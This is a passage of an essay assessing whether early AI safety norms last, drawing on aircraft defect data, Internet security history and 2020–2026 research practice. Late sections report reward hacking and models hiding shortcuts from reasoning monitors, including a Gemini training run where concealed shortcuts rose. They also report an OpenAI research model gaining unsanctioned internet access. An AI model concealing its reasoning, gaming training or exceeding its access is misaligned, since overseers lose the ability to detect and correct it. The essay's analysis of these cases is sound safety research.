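The second premise is that early choices last. Hendrycks and Mazeika support it with the estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. The estimate comes from a 1984 report on safety in military aircraft purchasing, which F. Ronald Frola and C. O. Miller wrote for the US Department of Defense. It has become well known partly through Leveson's work.

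The share of critical safety decisions said to be made early in development is best read as a rule of thumb. Measuring it would require listing every decision that affected safety, judging which were critical and agreeing on where "early" ends. Even an exact count would not show how hard the decisions were to reverse. It would also cover only the development of a particular aircraft, which begins when a customer wants one, and not the years of general research beforehand.

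More recent evidence comes from two drone programmes at a large aerospace company. In 2017, researchers who had examined seven years of the company's records reported that the drones had missed 58 of their requirements, out of 211 for the two systems as a whole. (The count includes some requirements more than once.) With the help of the company's engineers, the researchers traced each defect to the decision that had caused it. Thirty-two originated before the company froze the concept, which is when it settles what kind of aircraft to build. Another 25 came from the detailed design work that followed, and one came later.

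The early mistakes stayed hidden for a long time. Engineers detected only 15 of the 58 defects before they froze the design. They found 19 during testing and 24 when the drones were already in service. Correcting a defect from the concept stage during testing took about 15 times as many steps as correcting it immediately would have. For defects found in service, the figure was 13 times, lower only because the company usually changed the requirement or the way people operated the drone instead of repairing the defect. In their conclusion, the researchers describe the 13 as a comparison between early and late mistakes, but they calculated it by comparing late and immediate discovery of the same early mistakes.

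This is good evidence that an early choice can last. Nobody at the company defended the original mistake, but by the time it was discovered, leaving it in place was cheaper than fixing it.

The cost figures give Hendrycks and Mazeika less support. The researchers assigned each stage the cost of its own work and of the rework its mistakes would probably require. By that measure, 86% of the total cost arose before the company froze the design, but only 34% before it froze the concept. More than half arose in between, when engineers knew what they were building and were working out the details. The claim that early decisions matter most can therefore be true only if "early" includes detailed design as well as the initial idea.

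Research done before any product exists comes earlier than anything the drone figures cover, so they cannot show how much it matters. They also come from one company and concern missed requirements in general, such as range or cooling, rather than safety. But they do suggest where early research could be useful. The largest group of defects came from the analysis of requirements, when engineers had to estimate what each part of the aircraft could do and how one requirement would affect another. These estimates would be more reliable if researchers had already measured what a safety feature costs and how well it works. This supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to develop metrics and cheaper safety features more than it supports their claim about founder effects. Early research can also reveal only so much, since 13 of the defects were not found until the final flight tests.

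Good early decisions do not last automatically either. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her book on system safety, Leveson writes that accidents often happen after a safe design has become unsafe because somebody changed the system or its surroundings and broke an assumption behind the original safety analysis. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. It behaved differently in the airliner, pilots did not know about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. Leveson recommends recording the reasons and assumptions behind each decision where later engineers will find them. For AI, this would mean that early safety work must be maintained to keep its value.

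### Two repairs to the Internet

Hendrycks and Mazeika's other example of a lasting early choice is the Internet, whose designers gave little thought to security. Engineers have been trying to add it ever since, with widely varying success.

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989, is the system the Internet's networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. In its original form, networks accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to its addresses. The announcement spread abroad, and YouTube was unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

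Engineers had proposed secure versions of BGP well before then. Since 2011, holders of Internet addresses have been able to publish a signed record of which network may announce them, so that other networks can reject false claims. Such records did not cover half of the routes in IPv4, the older and larger part of the address system, until May 2024. Even that figure overstates the protection, because a record does nothing unless other networks check it. A record also confirms only where a route is supposed to end, so an attacker can still lie about the path to it. A standard for checking the whole path appeared in 2017, but hardly anyone uses it.

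The web also began without encryption, so anyone on the route between a reader and a website could read or alter the pages. Netscape, then the leading browser company, introduced an encrypted version in 1995. Banks and shops adopted it, but most other sites did not. In Mozilla's measurements of its Firefox browser, about 39% of page loads used encryption at the end of 2015 and 81% did by early 2020.

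Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in 2013 gave companies a new reason to encrypt their websites. An encrypted website needs a certificate that proves its identity, and owners usually had to buy one and install it by hand. From December 2015, a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt gave certificates away and automated the work. Browser makers also put pressure on owners, and from July 2018 Google's Chrome, the most popular browser, labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure".

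Web encryption differs from BGP mainly in who benefits. A website that turns on encryption protects its own visitors at once, whatever other sites do. A network that publishes a record of its routes depends on thousands of other networks to check it. A network that checks routes mostly protects other people's addresses, and it risks cutting off its own customers by mistake. A few browser makers could also put pressure on every website, while nobody had that kind of influence over BGP. Progress on BGP did speed up after some of the largest carriers, starting with AT&T in 2019, began to reject false routes.

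The Internet example therefore supports a weaker premise than Hendrycks and Mazeika need to argue for founder effects. Starting out insecure caused problems in both cases, but how long the insecurity lasted depended as much on incentives as on the original design. The web's history better fits their argument for having solutions ready for a crisis. Encryption had been available for 18 years when Snowden gave companies a reason to use it widely, so they did not have to invent it in a hurry.

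Some safety measures for advanced AI would resemble web encryption. A company can add a monitoring system to its own model and benefit from it without waiting for anyone else. An agreement to delay dangerous research is more like BGP, since one company's delay achieves little unless its rivals also delay. For measures like this, it would be valuable to set a norm early and very hard to add one later.

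## What became of AI safety norms from 2020 to 2026

AI researchers and companies have tried several safety norms since 2020. What happened to those norms is more relevant to Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument than accidents at power plants are, because AI research is the field the two hoped to change.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers doing theoretical work could write that it did not apply to them. The organisers gave mixed signals about whether a bad statement could lead to rejection. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the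 conference's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, ranging from 25% in theory to 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions.

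In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

The statements also tended to be more positive than negative. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", a measure they admit is crude, and found averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements and found that some authors left out negative consequences altogether. The harms that authors did mention were mostly familiar. In the sample, 24% of statements discussed bias, 21% robustness and 19% privacy.

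Ashurst and colleagues thought that one year, with little guidance for authors, was too short to judge what the requirement could achieve. In 2021, after that single year, new organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist, saying that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. One of its questions was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. Authors could now put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised by one page.

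The checklist is still in use. According to the instructions reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), a NeurIPS-format paper, the organisers reject any paper without the checklist, but generally not for answering "No". Authors therefore have to answer the question about harms but don't have to discuss any. In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical methods, the answer is "No", with the explanation that the paper mentions a benefit but doesn't address negative impacts. That is at least honest, and a paper on statistical testing may have few harms to discuss.

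Other conferences copied the checklist. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs major conferences on language technology, based its own partly on the 2021 NeurIPS version. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined the answers for 3,214 papers at a 2025 ACL conference in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* and report that 53% of authors dismissed the possible risks of their work. Some were probably right, since plenty of language research is harmless. The 6% of checklists with contradictory answers are harder to excuse, as are the 44.9% of explanations for a "No" that Jinnath and Zhao judged poor, many of which were very short or empty.

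NeurIPS set a precedent that spread to other conferences with its weaknesses intact. This is a kind of founder effect, though not the one Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped for. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) blames the format, arguing that a long checklist teaches researchers to think of ethics as bureaucracy and never reaches the paper's readers. The claim about readers is overstated, because NeurIPS publishes the checklist with the paper. The claim about bureaucracy is plausible, but many of the 2020 statements were also thin, even though they were free text.

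Better evidence on whether ethics review changes research comes from ICLR, another large conference, which publishes rejected papers along with their reviews. Reviewers there can flag a paper over an ethical concern. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) located later versions of 446 papers that had been flagged and then rejected or withdrawn. Of these, 217 had no changes relevant to the concern, and another 153 had mainly changes in wording. Only 76, or 17%, had changes in methods or procedures, such as removing details that identified people or adding safety evaluations.

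Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper was rejected. One author told Nishi and colleagues that reviews serve "mostly to filter out papers". The 17% may understate the flags' influence, because it excludes accepted papers, whose authors may have made the changes reviewers wanted, and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag.

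Law played no obvious part in this result, and commercial rivalry played only a small one. Researchers were competing for places at conferences, and most reviewers judged them on technical results. In most of the 25 review histories Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. Hendrycks and Mazeika expected safety concerns to become normal once researchers had a routine way of dealing with them. At these conferences, mentioning harms became routine, but acting on them was much less so. One remedy Nishi and colleagues propose is to review projects before the experiments are finished, which fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to build safety in early.

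### The X-Risk Sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika's own questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, is more demanding than the NeurIPS checklist, but it never had a conference's authority behind it.

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), co-written by Hendrycks and Mazeika, contains an early example. The completed sheet argues that better forecasts would improve institutions' decisions and so lower the risk of conflict, making countries less likely to rush to turn AI into weapons. Each step is possible, but the chain is long. When the sheets appeared, one critic objected that researchers could construct a chain like this for almost any AI paper, so the sheets would encourage those with nothing to say about safety to claim that their work helped.

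A colleague of Hendrycks replied that researchers make such claims anyway, in conversation and to funders, and that a sheet at least puts them in writing where others can attack them. The colleague would have required sheets only for papers that claim to be about safety or whose authors want safety funding. The forecasting paper supports both sides. Its argument is weak, but readers can see that because the authors had to write it down.

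The organisers of the 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop offered $100,000 in prizes instead of imposing a requirement. Half the money was for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. This followed Hendrycks and Woodside's plan to offer prizes before expecting everyone to take part. But there is little sign that researchers outside Hendrycks's circle went on to use the sheets regularly. The simplest explanation is that nobody who controlled publication or funding asked for them. The history of the NeurIPS checklist suggests that requiring the sheets would have produced many more of them without necessarily making researchers think much harder.

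### The line between safety and capabilities

The norm against capabilities externalities was the more ambitious of the two proposals. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2024) examined whether the field's own measures of safety could support it. The team gave dozens of language models a general capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated how closely it correlated with the models' scores on various safety benchmarks.

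Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capability. One such benchmark was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company can report safety progress on such a benchmark simply by releasing a more capable model. Some measures of calibration were much less tied to capability, which supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier advice to work on calibration. The correlations describe the models available at the time and show only which scores tend to rise together. A particular method might still raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making it more capable in general.

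The study found that researchers often lacked the instruments to apply the norm. Two years later, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that the people who cared most about safety had not followed the norm either. His essay *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), published in August and subtitled "Pragmatism and Pessimization", describes how alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, helped build the products that set off the AI race. "Pessimization" is Ngo's term for producing the opposite of one's stated goals.

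Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers developed the method partly as a step towards supervising more advanced systems. It also made language models far more useful. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. OpenAI then used InstructGPT's techniques in ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 drew billions of dollars into the field. Ngo describes similar developments at DeepMind and Anthropic.

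Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Ngo finds this hard to reconcile with the InstructGPT result. However, that comparison may overstate RLHF's benefits, because the model was trained to produce answers preferred by people similar to those who judged it.

According to Ngo, two things went wrong. First, individuals could always find a reason why speeding up some part of AI would help safety in the long run. A popular one was that progress now would use up the easy gains and prevent a more sudden jump later. People applied this argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness, until hardly anything was left that might slow progress down. Second, the community was too reluctant to criticise powerful people who reasoned this way. Ngo says he was reluctant too, and recalls downvoting an online post on the subject for fear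 of alienating OpenAI.

Much of this happened before Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the norm down in June 2022, so it is not evidence that researchers abandoned their version. But an older, vaguer version already existed in the plan to advance alignment faster than capabilities. A few people made sacrifices to follow it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, kept its research private by default, partly out of concern about capabilities.

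The best reply in the comments is from Sam, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Sam accepts that much alignment research made AI more commercially valuable and sped up investment, but says this was more or less bound to happen, because many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, and fixing them improves the product. Sam argues that Ngo needed to show that the safety benefits were close to zero. Today's systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Sam thinks alignment research is probably part of the reason.

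Ngo answered that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and that much of what went well may have been luck. This is reasonable, but it limits what Ngo can claim. In the essay, Ngo criticizes researchers who stopped checking their reasons, but does not confidently claim that speeding up AI was bad for the world. One can accept that criticism and still think RLHF was worth developing.

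The measurements Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed would not have settled this dispute. They might have shown how much RLHF improved a model, but not how much money a popular chatbot would attract.

Another commenter, Jan, from a research group in Prague, explained why restraint is hard to sustain. In early 2023 the group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as letting them write out their thoughts. It thought these ideas would probably advance capabilities, so it did not publish them and worked on theory instead. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has since improved. Competition best explains the norm's failure, if that includes researchers competing for money and standing as well as companies competing with each other. A stronger culture might have helped, but it would have had to reward people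 for work they chose not to do.

### What companies disclose and what they leave alone

Academic researchers expect one another to publish how they did their work. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere use the Foundation Model Transparency Index to track whether AI companies have kept this habit, scoring each company out of 100 for what it discloses about its main model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that it had fallen to 40.

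Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new questions and companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened after release. Rivals could profit from some of this information, so competition is a natural explanation. Wan and colleagues suggest that several of the leading developers avoid embarrassingly low scores but have no reason to aim for high ones. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most of them do.

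A newer norm, against penalising AI models during training for what they write in their reasoning, has held up better. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers look for signs of cheating or deception. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI warned against penalising models for such signs, after finding in experiments that the penalties taught a model to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Google has a policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

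In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* reported that staff had accidentally broken this policy by applying a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like progress to anyone who read only the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google published the episode as an example of why it has the policy.

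The norm has two advantages that the rule against capabilities externalities lacked. As with web encryption, a company that follows it benefits whatever its rivals do. It also tells engineers exactly what to avoid, so they can recognise a breach. Culture helped too, because researchers identified the danger and told others about it before the accident. But good intentions did not prevent the accident, so a company that relies on this norm needs technical checks on its training runs. The norm might also come under more pressure if another training method made models much more capable but their reasoning harder to read.

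### A crisis and a ready idea

Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed from Milton Friedman the claim that people in a crisis use the ideas already available. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 came close to testing this claim. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

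A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the system. British regulators already required something similar of nuclear sites in 1988, when an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. A public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and they became a legal duty in 1992. The oil industry thus adopted an existing idea after a disaster, as Friedman's remark would suggest.

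Researchers had adapted the idea to AI well before OpenAI's pause. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers should have to show regulators that their activities keep each major risk below a set threshold. For example, they suggested 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control. They drew on the regulation of industries such as nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect reactor core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They wanted evidence about both the AI model and the company, including its safety culture.

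The claim about crises holds up fairly well here. Others had spent years working out how safety cases might apply to AI, so OpenAI did not have to invent them in a few weeks. The September incident was probably not the only cause. In August, when OpenAI announced an earlier pause of some of its training, Axios reported that the company was going to rewrite its safety rules.

The episode gives less support to the idea that norms among machine-learning researchers were decisive. Safety cases came from engineering and regulation, and OpenAI could have adopted them even if most of the field had ignored them. It also adopted them without the regulator that Wasil and colleagues had in mind. A company that adopts safety cases voluntarily can decide how much evidence is enough, and can change its mind when a rival gets ahead. The pause shows that a company can sometimes stop despite competition,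 but it lasted less than two weeks.

A safety case also depends on the quality of the research it cites. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for several habits common in high-risk engineering. Nine substantively discussed the remaining risks or the limits of their results, so that norm seems well established. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded this tiny sample, and Navaie calculates that the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. Even then, a company writing a safety case would often have to rely on results that nobody outside the original team had verified.
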